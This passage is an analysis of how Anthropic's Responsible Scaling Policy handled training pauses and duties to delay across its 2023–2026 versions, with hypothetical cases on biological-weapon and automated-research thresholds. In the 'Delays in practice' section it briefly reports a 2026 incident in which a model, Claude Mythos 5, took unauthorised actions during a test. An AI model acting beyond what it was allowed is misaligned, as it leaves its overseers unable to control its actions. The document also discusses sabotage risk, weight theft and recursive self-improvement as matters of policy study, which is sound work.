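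It is unclear whether Opus 4 ever needed ASL-3 security without having it. The duty begins when Anthropic determines that it cannot rule out the threshold, which may be well before release, and the weights already exist by then. Neither document says when Anthropic made that determination or when its security met the standard. If the security came later, Anthropic should have used an interim measure, such as an isolated network, and it may have done so. Anthropic narrowed the standard only eight days before the release, so it is reasonable to ask whether it could have met the old one, but the timing alone does not show that it broke any rule.

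The activation also left far fewer situations in which section 6.2 would apply. Anthropic could now use the ASL-3 safeguards for any later model that crossed CBRN-3, and the security safeguards for any that crossed AI R&D-4. The training pause would have become relevant again only if Anthropic stopped meeting the Security Standard (for instance, because it failed a yearly reapproval) or found that the standard was not sufficient for a new model.

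### Ruling out AI R&D-4 for Claude Opus 4.6

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that it had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold. It added that confidently ruling out the threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It had reported the same problem with Claude Opus 4.5.

One likely reason is that the models had passed the autonomy checkpoint. Anthropic had used that checkpoint to rule out both AI research thresholds for weaker models. A model past the checkpoint may still be unable to replace a researcher, who also has to choose what to try next and notice when a result looks wrong. Those abilities are hard to measure with a test score, so Anthropic has to rely more on people's opinions.

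Under the policy, such doubts should count in favour of stronger safeguards. But the policy doesn't specify how subjective the evidence can become before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who judge Anthropic's case, should reject it.

Even if they had said no for Opus 4.6, a pause would have been unlikely. Anthropic already had ASL-3 security, on its own reading of the standard, so the main new requirement would have been the written case about the risk of the model pursuing misaligned goals. Anthropic had begun preparing for this when it launched Opus 4.5, by committing to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published the Opus 4.6 report with the February statement.

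AI R&D-5 would have been harder to handle. If Anthropic had treated Opus 4.6 as past AI R&D-4, it would also have had to confirm that the model did not need ASL-4 safeguards, which version 2.2 did not yet specify in detail. Section 6.2 had no rule for what to do without them. On 24 February, two weeks after the statement, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0.

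## The 2026 texts: a duty to delay in two competitive situations

In version 3.0, Anthropic dropped all of section 6.2, including the interim measures, the rules on withdrawing or deleting a model, and the requirement to pause training if ASL-3 security was not in place. Anthropic must now delay its work in two situations, which are set out in a short appendix about competitors. Otherwise, it decides whether a model's benefits justify its risks and explains its reasoning in a Risk Report.

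### What Anthropic plans and what it recommends

The core of version 3.0 is a table of four dangers. AI might help people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons, help stronger teams to make new ones, sabotage the organisations that rely on it, or automate research so thoroughly that progress becomes dangerously fast. Radiological and nuclear weapons, which the 2025 thresholds covered, are no longer in it. For each danger, one column lists what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do, and a second lists what every leading developer should do. Anthropic wants to promote the measures in the second column but wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

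For known weapons, the two columns nearly match. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections and expects them to keep meeting the standard it recommends for the industry.

Anthropic's recommendations and its own plans are much further apart for automated research. It recommends that a developer at that stage make a strong argument that nobody, including a team backed by a leading state, could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. The argument should also cover malicious insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", and the possibility that the models have dangerous goals of their own. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research projects, keep central logs of its AI development and have AI search them for problems, assess Claude's behaviour systematically, improve its internal search for jailbreaks, and publish Risk Reports with outside review.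 Anthropic could carry out this whole plan and still be unable to stop a state from stealing its weights.

Many of these plans come from the Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals are "not hard commitments". Anthropic must report any goal it misses, but it does not have to stop anything. By April 2026, it had met two of the goals by launching the security projects and finishing an internal report on how its data retention policies affected its safeguards.

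A public goal can motivate staff, but less strongly than the earlier policy did, because a late safeguard no longer delays a product. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic credited the earlier policy with pushing it to build better classifiers, and said it had hoped the policy would make important safeguards "requirements for launching (and training) new models".

### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

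Anthropic mainly argues that AI safety is a collective action problem. The danger depends on every AI developer, so one company can make its own models safe without making the world much safer. If that company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the paused company loses its ability to do useful safety research and to benefit the public. A pause could therefore leave the world less safe. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

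This reverses Anthropic's position in 2023, when it refused to treat a competitor's dangerous release as a reason to accept the same danger from its own models.

The argument for continuing is strongest when rivals are close behind, careless and unlikely to slow down. It is weaker if Anthropic's own progress makes those rivals hurry, because a pause might then slow them too. Amodei acknowledged in his November essay that "being ahead also accelerates the field", although he thought a leading company could prompt others to adopt better safety practices. Nobody has a reliable estimate of either effect, and the argument depends on which is larger.

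The February announcement gave three further reasons. The first was that capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

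Under the 2024 and 2025 texts, Anthropic had to apply the stronger safeguards whenever it could not rule out the danger, so ambiguous results alone are a poor reason to drop a pause. Anthropic was more concerned that uncertain results would not persuade other companies or governments to act. Its second reason was that the political climate had turned against regulation.

The third reason was that Anthropic might be unable to meet the highest safety levels alone. Its example was SL5, the top level of a security scale from the research organisation RAND. RAND considers SL5 "currently not possible" and likely to require help from the national security community. But for automated research, Anthropic now recommends that the industry adopt security roughly in line with SL4, one level lower. The example therefore somewhat overstates how hard the recommendation would be to meet, though SL4 would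 still be very demanding.

Anthropic could have kept the old structure and made the ASL-4 and ASL-5 standards easy to meet, but it rejected that option because this would "undermine the intended spirit" of the policy. This is a fair argument for the rewrite, because a pause that depends on an undemanding standard protects nobody and may falsely reassure the public.

Anthropic still supported a coordinated pause in June 2026, when it called for a global agreement to pause or at least slow the development of new frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026).

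### The two duties to delay

Appendix A of the policy describes three situations. The first two concern highly capable models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | When it applies | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
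| Competitors have strong safety measures | Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind | Delay development and deployment as needed until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |
| General upleveling | Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better protection, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay anything |

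If Anthropic is in the lead, the duty to delay is in some ways stricter than the old training pause. It can begin before the model exists, and it covers all development, whereas the 2024 pause mostly concerned pretraining. The safety argument should also follow the industry recommendations, which call for protection from insiders whom the ASL-3 Security Standard had left out of its scope.

However, Amodei wrote that leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If that is right, Anthropic would seldom have clear evidence that no competitor will "soon" catch up.

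Even when the duty applies, delaying shrinks the lead that the duty depends on. Suppose Anthropic is eight months ahead and needs a year to make its models safe. It would have to delay, but its competitors would keep working, and once Anthropic no longer believed its lead was significant, it could resume with the safety work unfinished. The duty is also harder to start than to end, because it starts only if Anthropic has "clear evidence" of its lead but ends when Anthropic stops believing the lead is significant.

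The second duty has the opposite problem, since one competitor with weak protections is enough to cancel it. If four competitors had excellent protections and a fifth did not, Anthropic would not have to delay, even if its own protections were worse than those of the other four. Appendix A does not specify which developers count as competitors, so it is unclear whether a company in China with weak protections would cancel the duty. It is also unclear whether Anthropic would have to match the safest competitor or only the group's general standard.

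This duty rests on the sensible idea that several companies might each be willing to wait if they knew the others would too. Anthropic hopes such commitments will help prevent an accidental race to the bottom. But companies keep many details of their security secret. If two rivals adopted the same rule and neither could show the other that its models were safe, neither would ever have to wait. The idea therefore depends on developers producing evidence that their competitors can check. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

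Under the 2024 and 2025 texts, doubts about what a model could do counted in favour of safeguards, and potentially of a pause. Both duties to delay in Appendix A require Anthropic to have good evidence first, so doubts about competitors count against them. The company promises to use its best judgment when the evidence is unclear but sets out no procedure for deciding, which presumably leaves the decision to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO).

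Neither duty covers a model that is dangerous only because it could help someone create weapons. The threshold that Anthropic revised in version 3.3 describes a model that might be able to replace one of the few hundred leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to create a new biological weapon with consequences at least as bad as COVID-19. Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to such a model. But if those protections were late or inadequate, Appendix A would not require a delay unless the model had also crossed the threshold for AI research.

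### How Anthropic decides in every other case

The most likely situation is probably a close race in which at least one competitor has weak or uncertain protections. Neither duty applies there, so Anthropic decides whether to continue based on its own assessment of risks and benefits.

In a Risk Report, Anthropic has to describe its models' capabilities and behaviour, its protections, and the risk that remains, and explain whether, and why, it believes the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the RSO approve the report and decide whether any development or deployment that depends on it can go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) receive the report afterwards. The policy sets no maximum level of risk, so the two executives could approve a quite dangerous model if they considered its benefits large enough.

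Approval is harder to get when competitors' risks play "a major role" in the argument for going ahead. Suppose a rival already sells a model that can help people make a biological weapon, and Anthropic's new model would give them much the same help. Anthropic could admit that the total danger is high but argue that its release would add little to it. It would then have to compare its models and protections with those of its competitors, explain the benefits of continuing, and report what it had done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The board and the LTBT would both have to approve.

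This gives the trust a veto, which it does not have over amendments to the policy. But the extra approval applies only to arguments about competitors. If Anthropic justified a risky release mainly by its value to medicine, the two executives could approve the report themselves. The policy also gives no further test for what counts as a major role, so somebody has to judge that.

A model can be in use before a report covers it. Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months. When it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis of the risks. If only its staff use a model, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that the model's risks significantly exceed those it has already analysed in public. In the next full report, it must discuss whether the decision to use the model still seems reasonable. By then, the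 model may have been doing research at Anthropic for months.

Outside review is similarly limited, because reviewers are free to publish their disagreements but cannot stop a model. Review is compulsory when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that an outside safety researcher could not properly judge its conclusions. Since version 3.2, the LTBT can also request a review in other cases. Reviewers receive the report within a week after the board and the LTBT do, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days, so their comments may arrive after the decision.

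Staff are another check, because they can report problems if they see the full evidence. Version 3.0 gave all employees with regular clearance the unredacted reports. In version 3.4, Anthropic reduced this to at least 200 employees, with a lightly redacted version for the rest, citing its growth and the sensitivity of some information. The change makes leaks less likely, but fewer people can notice a mistake in the most sensitive parts.

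### What version 3.1 added about pausing

In Appendix A, Anthropic now promises that it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer, even outside the three situations the appendix covers. This promise first appears in version 3.1, dated 2 April 2026, and remains in version 3.4. Version 3.1 also added a statement that the appendix does not prevent Anthropic from choosing not to train or deploy a model in other circumstances.

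Anthropic described the change in weaker terms elsewhere. In the changelog it wrote that it "may consider" pausing, and on its policy page it wrote that it "remain[s] free" to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. It added that this had already been true under version 3.0, and it did not regard the amendment as significant.

That is right about its duties, because a company can stop whether or not its own policy says so. "Strongly consider" is a slightly stronger commitment than "remain free", since it suggests that executives would have to take the option seriously. But they could discuss a pause briefly, reject it and still keep the commitment. The sentence also specifies no trigger, deadline or record of the discussion that an outsider could check.

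### How the definition of a highly capable model changed

The duties to delay apply only to highly capable models, so the definition of that term determines which models they cover. Anthropic has changed the definition twice.

In version 3.0, Anthropic counted a model as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. Readers pointed out that this could refer either to the overall progress of AI or to the productivity of researchers. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress, because they might still have to wait for chips, for example.

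In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it meant overall progress and gave two ways to reach the threshold. The first is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation is a substantial cause of the doubling, so that the trend could lead to still faster progress.

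The second route left a difficult case open. Without AI, progress might slow to half its usual pace, perhaps because new ideas had become harder to find, and AI might make up the difference. Progress would then be twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but no faster than before.

In version 3.4, Anthropic excluded this case. Progress must now also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate Anthropic observed before AI contributed significantly, over at least three generations of models. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose this earlier rate and the average for 2018 to 2024 were both a ninefold gain a year, and the conditions about automation and further acceleration are met unless the table indicates otherwise. Twice the earlier rate would then be an 81-fold gain a year (9 × 9).

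| Progress in one year | Expected progress without AI's help | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81× | 9× | Threshold met | Threshold met | Threshold met |
| 27× | 3× | Not met | Threshold met | Not met |
| 9× | 3× | Not met | Arguably met | Not met |

The last row is the steady case, where a ninefold gain would have taken two years at 3× a year, so AI has doubled the pace. Under version 3.1, Anthropic might still have argued that the threshold was not met because the trend would not lead to faster progress. Version 3.4 rules out that argument. The middle row shows that the new comparison also excludes some real acceleration, since a 27-fold gain is a year and a half of progress at that row's old pace.

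Anthropic said it wanted the threshold to capture the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems speed up the development of their own successors. If other factors slow progress as much as AI speeds it up, the pace will probably stay the same, so the exclusion fits that aim. It also restores version 3.0's comparison with past progress.

Automated research carries risks even when progress stays steady. AI might be doing much of the work on the next generation of models and have many opportunities to sabotage it, and anyone who stole the weights would gain a very useful research tool. Progress could also jump if whatever had been slowing it down went away. Anthropic covers sabotage under a separate threshold, but crossing that threshold does not create a duty to delay. The route based on replacing researchers still applies when progress is steady, but it requires models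 that can do the work of the whole research staff.

Version 3.4 also requires that continuing the trend "seems likely to" bring even greater acceleration, while version 3.1 required only that it "could". Both changes make the threshold harder to reach, which narrows the duties to delay.

Anthropic nevertheless announced in November 2026 that it had met the threshold. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported a METR estimate from around the same time that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR believed that AI's help explained much of the increase. The estimate supports Anthropic's determination but measures something slightly different. It concerns only one kind of task, and it compares progress with the previous year. The policy compares progress with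 what it would have been without AI's help and with the best earlier period, and the previous year may be neither.

From that point, whether Anthropic had a duty to delay depended on its competitors and on how well its own protections compared.

### Delays in practice

Anthropic has stopped some of its work at least twice since version 3.4 took effect, apparently without the policy requiring it to.

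The first time was in the summer of 2026. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks. The pause followed two incidents reported in late July, including one in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reported that the models were deliberately running without their normal cyber safeguards as part of a test. Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and gave its pretraining researchers safety tasks. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its normal job.

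Both reports connect this pause to the incidents. The policy does not list incidents as a reason to pause, and Anthropic did not announce that it had crossed the research threshold until November, so it was probably using the freedom it had spelled out in April.

Anthropic's October share prospectus gave little reason to expect another pause. It warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, concluded from a close reading that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators but would not slow down on its own. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) took the business plan to mean that Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals if it did not achieve recursive self-improvement. If he is right, Anthropic has a strong reason not to wait for long.

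About five weeks later, Anthropic announced a delay anyway. Amodei wrote that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main aim was to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour fits human values and intentions). Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

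The sources differ on what Anthropic paused. Eadicicco described a pause in general releases, and the headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, also refers to a release. But the passage StanislavKrym quotes from Amodei's essay is about pretraining, so Anthropic had delayed development as well. The delay affected one model at one company, so it was much narrower than the general pause in AI development that Amodei considered infeasible.

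Amodei did not attribute the delay to the Responsible Scaling Policy in that passage. He described it as a proactive decision to hold the company to "a higher standard of safety", not a response to an incident. The policy probably did not require the delay either. By Amodei's account, the race was too close for Anthropic to have a clear lead. The second duty would have applied only if all relevant competitors had strong protections and Anthropic's were worse, and he did not suggest that.

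The delay has much the same form as the training pause that Anthropic had removed in February. The company set a standard for security and alignment, found that it had not yet met that standard, and held back pretraining. Under the 2024 and 2025 texts, however, the security standard was public and Anthropic had to wait until it met that standard. In November, Anthropic set its own standard and could decide in January whether it had made enough progress. As of early December, Anthropic had not amended the policy to require similar delays in future.

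Outsiders can't easily tell how much the delay set Anthropic back. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next few weeks fine-tuning them anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause after such a public statement. Neither offered direct evidence. The staff transfers are harder to explain as part of a normal development cycle. Nolan reported that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Investors did not seem worried, as ABC News reported that the shares rose 15.9% that day.

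In the same essay, Amodei proposed laws that would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. Anthropic's earlier policies had required something close to this of Anthropic alone. A law would bind its competitors too, which would address the collective-action problem. Amodei also suggested a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, and said Anthropic would try a 14-day version itself.

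## What each version would require in the same four situations

The four cases below are hypothetical, and the facts of each stay the same under every version of the policy. In cases A, B and C, the danger is that a model could help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. In case D, the danger is automated AI research.

- Case A: Halfway through pretraining, a model passes a test for this kind of weapons help, and Anthropic cannot show that the result is a false alarm. The company has only ASL-2 security and ASL-2 protections against misuse.
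- Case B: Anthropic has finished training a model with the same ability. Its security meets ASL-3 and it has defined ASL-4, but experts can still get past its protections against misuse.
- Case C: Anthropic released a model under ASL-2 safeguards and later discovers that the model has had this ability all along.
- Case D: A model can automate enough AI research to cross the relevant threshold in every version that has one. Anthropic has ASL-3 safeguards, which would not keep out a determined state. A rival with weak protections will have a similar model within a few months.

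Each answer assumes that Anthropic follows the text and does not amend it. Cases A and C are somewhat artificial under the current text, because Anthropic has had ASL-3 protections since May 2025. The answers for those cases also assume that the protections do not yet cover the model in question.

In the table, "release" means giving customers access. "Unclear" means the policy's text is ambiguous, and the two readings follow. The rows marked "A, insider" change one fact in case A, as explained below.

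| Case | Text | Does training stop? | Does release stop? | Substitute allowed | What lets work resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | Yes, as soon as the model passes the test | Yes | None | Training: ASL-3 containment measures, including a definition of ASL-4. Release: ASL-3 deployment measures as well |
| A | 2024–2025 | Yes, once Anthropic decides that it cannot rule out the danger | Unclear: yes until Anthropic meets both ASL-3 Standards, or no if interim measures match them | Interim measures for holding the weights, and perhaps for release | Training: ASL-3 security that is sufficient for the model. Release: the ASL-3 Deployment Standard as well |
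| A | Current | No | Unclear: yes if the plan to maintain ASL-3 protections is binding, or no if Anthropic may depart from it and report this | No set standard | Training: nothing to resume. Release: ASL-3 protections, if the plan is binding |
| A, insider | 2.1 | Unclear: yes if "most insider risk" includes engineers with access, or no if it does not | Unclear, for the same reason | As in case A | Controls on engineers with access |
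| A, insider | 2.2 | No | No | None needed | Nothing to resume |
| B | 2023 | Unclear: no under the detailed procedure, or yes under a general sentence | Yes, except perhaps for vetted users | None for the general public | ASL-3 deployment measures |
| B | 2024–2025 | Unclear: no under a footnote about training, or yes under a general rule about "further scaling" | Unclear for the general public: yes until Anthropic meets the standard, or no if interim measures match it | Access controls and monitoring for staff and trusted users; perhaps interim measures for everyone | ASL-3 Deployment Standard |
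| B | Current | No | Unclear, as in case A | No set standard | As in case A |
| C | 2023 | Unclear: yes until containment measures are ready, or no because the model is already finished | Yes for new customers; existing ones normally keep access | In an emergency, minimum extra safeguards for existing customers | Not specified; presumably the ASL-3 measures |
| C | 2024–2025 | Yes, for any pretraining run at or above this model's level | Only if interim measures are inadequate | Interim measures that match ASL-3 | Training: ASL-3 security. Sales after a withdrawal: the ASL-3 Deployment Standard |
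| C | Current | No | Unclear, as in case A | No set standard | As in case A |
| D | 2023 | Unclear: yes if ASL-4 includes AI research, or no if it does not | Unclear, for the same reason | None, except in an extreme emergency | ASL-4 measures |
| D | 2024–2025 | Unclear: yes if Anthropic may not keep such a model without stronger security, or no if only missing ASL-3 security leads to a pause | Unclear, for the same reason | Lower safeguards, because of the rival | Stronger security, or a decision to lower the requirement |
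| D | Current | No | No | None needed, but Anthropic must justify its decision | Nothing to resume |

### Case A: continuing to train without adequate security

Training would have to stop under both the 2023 and the 2024–2025 texts, but possibly later under the 2024–2025 ones. The 2023 text required a stop based on the test result alone. Under the later texts, training could continue while staff finished their assessment, which Anthropic aimed to do within about a month. In a four-month run, about a quarter of the training could therefore take place after the test result.

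Under the current text, Anthropic could continue training the model because neither duty to delay covers weapons. It might not have to tell the public about the model. Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover all released models, but they must cover an unreleased one only if staff are using it and it poses much greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier models did. Anthropic would not have to report on a model that is unusual only in its knowledge of biology until customers get access.

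The policy is ambiguous about whether Anthropic could then release the model. Its plan for this kind of danger commits the company to "maintain equally or more robust measures over time", starting from its ASL-3 protections. Read literally, this means Anthropic can't release a model that can help with biological weapons unless the safeguards are at least as strong as those protections.

But a footnote describes that column of the policy as an overview of commitments made elsewhere, and the relevant commitment is looser. Once Anthropic has described a protection in a Risk Report, it must either keep to the description or disclose noteworthy departures, generally in a later report. It should also make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting departures, but not temporary ones, do not raise the risk significantly. The footnote makes the looser reading somewhat more convincing, and under that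 reading Anthropic could release the model and disclose the weaker protections afterwards.

### Case A with an insider as the only security gap

Now suppose Anthropic's protections against misuse are ready and its security meets the ASL-3 Standard, except that an engineer with permanent access to the systems that process the weights could copy them and sell them to a competitor.

Under version 2.1, Anthropic probably has to pause training. That version required controls against "most insider risk", and most of the risk of theft presumably comes from people who can reach the weights. Good controls on everyone without access might be enough if "most" referred to the number of employees, but that reading is strained because a salesperson who cannot reach the weights contributes little risk.

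Under version 2.2, which excludes engineers with this kind of access, Anthropic can continue. A company in this position would probably have had to pause on 13 May 2025 and could have resumed the next day, when version 2.2 took effect, without changing its security.

The amendment matters if the engineer is acting for themselves, a competitor or a criminal gang, but not if the engineer is a highly sophisticated agent of a foreign government.

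Version 1.0 probably required a pause here too. Anthropic wanted security that made theft by "non-state attackers" unlikely, and it defined that term to include industrial espionage, without mentioning employees.

The current text allows training to continue whether or not this gap exists. For known biological weapons, even the industry-wide recommendations mention only precautions against "opportunistic theft", which may not cover an engineer's carefully planned theft.

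### Case B: training a stronger model before the last one is safe to release

If Anthropic cannot safely release its newest model, as in case B, no version before 2026 clearly requires it to stop building stronger ones, and the current version does not require this at all.

The 2023 text comes closest to requiring a pause in training. Its detailed procedure lets training continue because the containment measures are ready. But its more general sentence about pausing "training and deployment of that model" could mean that Anthropic needs both containment and deployment measures before it can train or deploy the model. Even on that reading, the pause might have little effect, because the model is already finished and Anthropic would mainly lose the chance to fine-tune it.

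In the 2024 and 2025 texts, a footnote deals with exactly this situation and treats ASL-3 security alone as enough to continue training. That footnote should prevail over the argument for a halt, which relies on the general rule that Anthropic "will restrict model deployment and further scaling" if it cannot show that it has met the ASL-3 safeguards, which here include protection against misuse.

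Even if release stopped, Anthropic's own staff could probably still use the model, as long as the company logged and monitored their use. Read strictly, the 2023 deployment measures, which also covered internal use, would bar staff from using the model until experts had tried and failed to get dangerous help from it. But the experts would have to use the model to run that test, so Anthropic probably didn't intend a complete ban on internal use.

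Anthropic made this explicit in 2024. Access controls and monitoring could replace the expert attacks required for general release when the model was limited to internal use, safety testing or sufficiently trusted customers. In case B, Anthropic could therefore use the model in its own research, including to help build the next model, and perhaps sell it to a few carefully vetted laboratories without releasing it to the public. The 2023 text had a similar provision for vetted users "in limited cases", with cancer research as its example.

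### Case C: how an old model could stop a new one

The 2024 and 2025 texts are strictest about training in case C, where the dangerous model is already on the market. By the time Anthropic discovers the danger, it is probably training a successor. It would have to pause that training if the successor had reached the older model's level, even though customers could keep using the older model under interim measures.

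That outcome fits the pause's purpose of preventing theft, but Anthropic would have found it awkward to explain to customers why it was selling one model while it could not continue training another.

The 2023 text is harder to apply. Its rule for released models doesn't mention training, which suggests that training could continue. But the rule falls under a general instruction to "pause training" if the containment measures are not ready, and in case C they are not. Because of this layout, the reading that requires a pause seems slightly better, though it is unclear whether the pause would cover only further training of the released model or its successor too. The successor would probably have passed the same test at its next assessment, and Anthropic would then have had to pause it anyway.

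Under the current text, Anthropic would most likely respond to case C by extending its existing ASL-3 classifiers to the model. It would not have to stop any training.

The public might not learn of the discovery for some time. Anthropic must publish a separate risk analysis "when we publicly deploy" a model that it determines is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. This seems to refer to the launch, which in case C was months ago. Anthropic could then wait to disclose the discovery until its next Risk Report, which might be up to six months after the last one. The rule could also be read to cover a determination made after the launch, but it would then have no clear deadline.

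For models that only staff use, the 30-day deadline clearly starts whenever Anthropic determines that the risks are significantly greater. So the public could hear about a newly discovered danger sooner if the model is used only inside the company than if it is on sale. This is probably a drafting accident.

### Case D: one careless rival

In case D, neither of the current duties to delay applies, because of the same rival. The rival is close behind, so Anthropic lacks clear evidence of a lead, and the rival's protections are weak, so Anthropic cannot say that all its competitors are well protected.

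Changing either fact would reverse the answer, assuming there are no other competitors. If the rival were two years behind, Anthropic would have to delay because of its lead. If the rival were just as close but had strong protections, Anthropic would have to delay until its own protections were at least as good. Anthropic's model and safeguards are the same in all three situations.

Anthropic would have to give some explanation for going ahead. It has promised to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks "in absolute terms", even if they add little to the danger from other companies' models. If the decision relied heavily on the comparison with the rival, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would have to approve it.

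The earlier texts are unclear about case D, because Anthropic has ASL-3 security but nothing stronger. If it lacked ASL-3 security too, all of them would require it to stop training.

Under the 2023 text, the answer depends on how Anthropic would have defined ASL-4. If the final definition had included AI research, Anthropic would have had to stop training, because it wrote that warning signs of ASL-4 "would necessitate pausing training" if the matching measures were not in place. If the definition had left it out, ASL-3 security might have been enough to continue. A pause seems more likely, because a model this capable would probably have met some other part of the definition too.

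Under version 2.0, training could probably continue, because ASL-3 security was the only firm requirement for this ability. Versions 2.1 and 2.2 required stronger security for a model that dramatically speeds up AI progress but had no rule on pausing training if that security was missing, so on a lenient reading, training could continue. The strict reading, which fits the rest of the policy better, is that Anthropic could not even store such a model without that security, so it could hardly train a better one.

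Even on that reading, the 2024 and 2025 texts allowed Anthropic to lower its Required Safeguards in response to a less careful rival. Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy had always included a warning that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. This describes the texts from 2024 on well, but it is a generous description of the 2023 text, whose emergency exception would not have covered a rival that was merely careless.

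Case D may soon stop being hypothetical, since Anthropic has announced that it has met the threshold for automated research. Zinner points out that the safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day before the announcement, put that model below the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the announcement was based on expectations about future models.

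Outsiders may also disagree with Anthropic about when a model crosses a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Under the policy, a model counts as highly capable only once Anthropic concludes that it is. In case D, Anthropic has no duty to delay either way. But if the rival were far behind or well protected, reaching that conclusion four months late would make the duty start four months late.

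Anthropic remains free to pause in case D, as it did when it put off pretraining its next model in November. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The duty to delay therefore lapses when a close rival has weak protections, which is also when a voluntary delay would set Anthropic back the most. Amodei also wrote that the company would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. That condition is much harder to meet than inadequate safeguards on one model, and it does not appear in the policy.

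## Whether the pause was a promise, and whether Anthropic broke it

Anthropic removed the training pause from its policy in February 2026, but people disagree about whether the company had promised to keep it. Critics have made three accusations, any of which could be true without the others: that Anthropic broke its own published rules, that it let people believe in a stronger commitment than the rules contained, and that it made a bad decision.

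### How Anthropic described the pause in 2023

In its launch post, Anthropic wrote that the ASL system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its ability to scale got ahead of its safety work. "Implicitly" is an odd word, because version 1.0 states the commitment to pause outright. Anthropic used nearly the same sentence in its submission to the British government, but there it also called the commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy and described the policy as a set of protocols "that we are unilaterally adopting".

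The word "unilaterally" matters because Anthropic later argued that a pause made little sense unless other companies paused too. In 2023 it hoped others would adopt similar policies, but its own commitment did not depend on their doing so.

The launch post also described one of the ASL-3 commitments in unusually strong terms. Anthropic said it would not deploy an ASL-3 model if expert testers found any meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse, and it contrasted this with merely promising to run the tests.

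But the same post partly supports Anthropic's later defence. The company called its commitments a "current best guess", and said that course corrections would almost certainly be necessary and that the board could approve changes. It also assured customers that the policy would not disrupt the availability of its products, and compared the policy to the safety testing of cars and aircraft before they go on sale.

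A reader of that post should have expected Anthropic to change its tests and safeguards, but had much less reason to expect it to remove the pause. Similarly, people expect an aircraft maker to ground any aircraft that fails its tests, even if it has revised those tests many times.

Some employees defended the commitment in stronger language. When a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, or for how long, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the general commitment from the second page. He called such criticism "exceedingly lazy". Mowshowitz's essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (1 April 2026) quotes the exchange as evidence that Anthropic's staff presented the policy as binding.

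Hubinger has since explained that he meant only that the policy was clear about where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. This is a fair reading of his reply, because the critic had complained that the policy was unclear. Hubinger was mostly right about what would trigger a pause, though the critic had a point about how long a pause would last. The exchange is weak evidence that anyone promised to keep the rule forever, but it shows an employee publicly insisting that Anthropic had committed to pausing.

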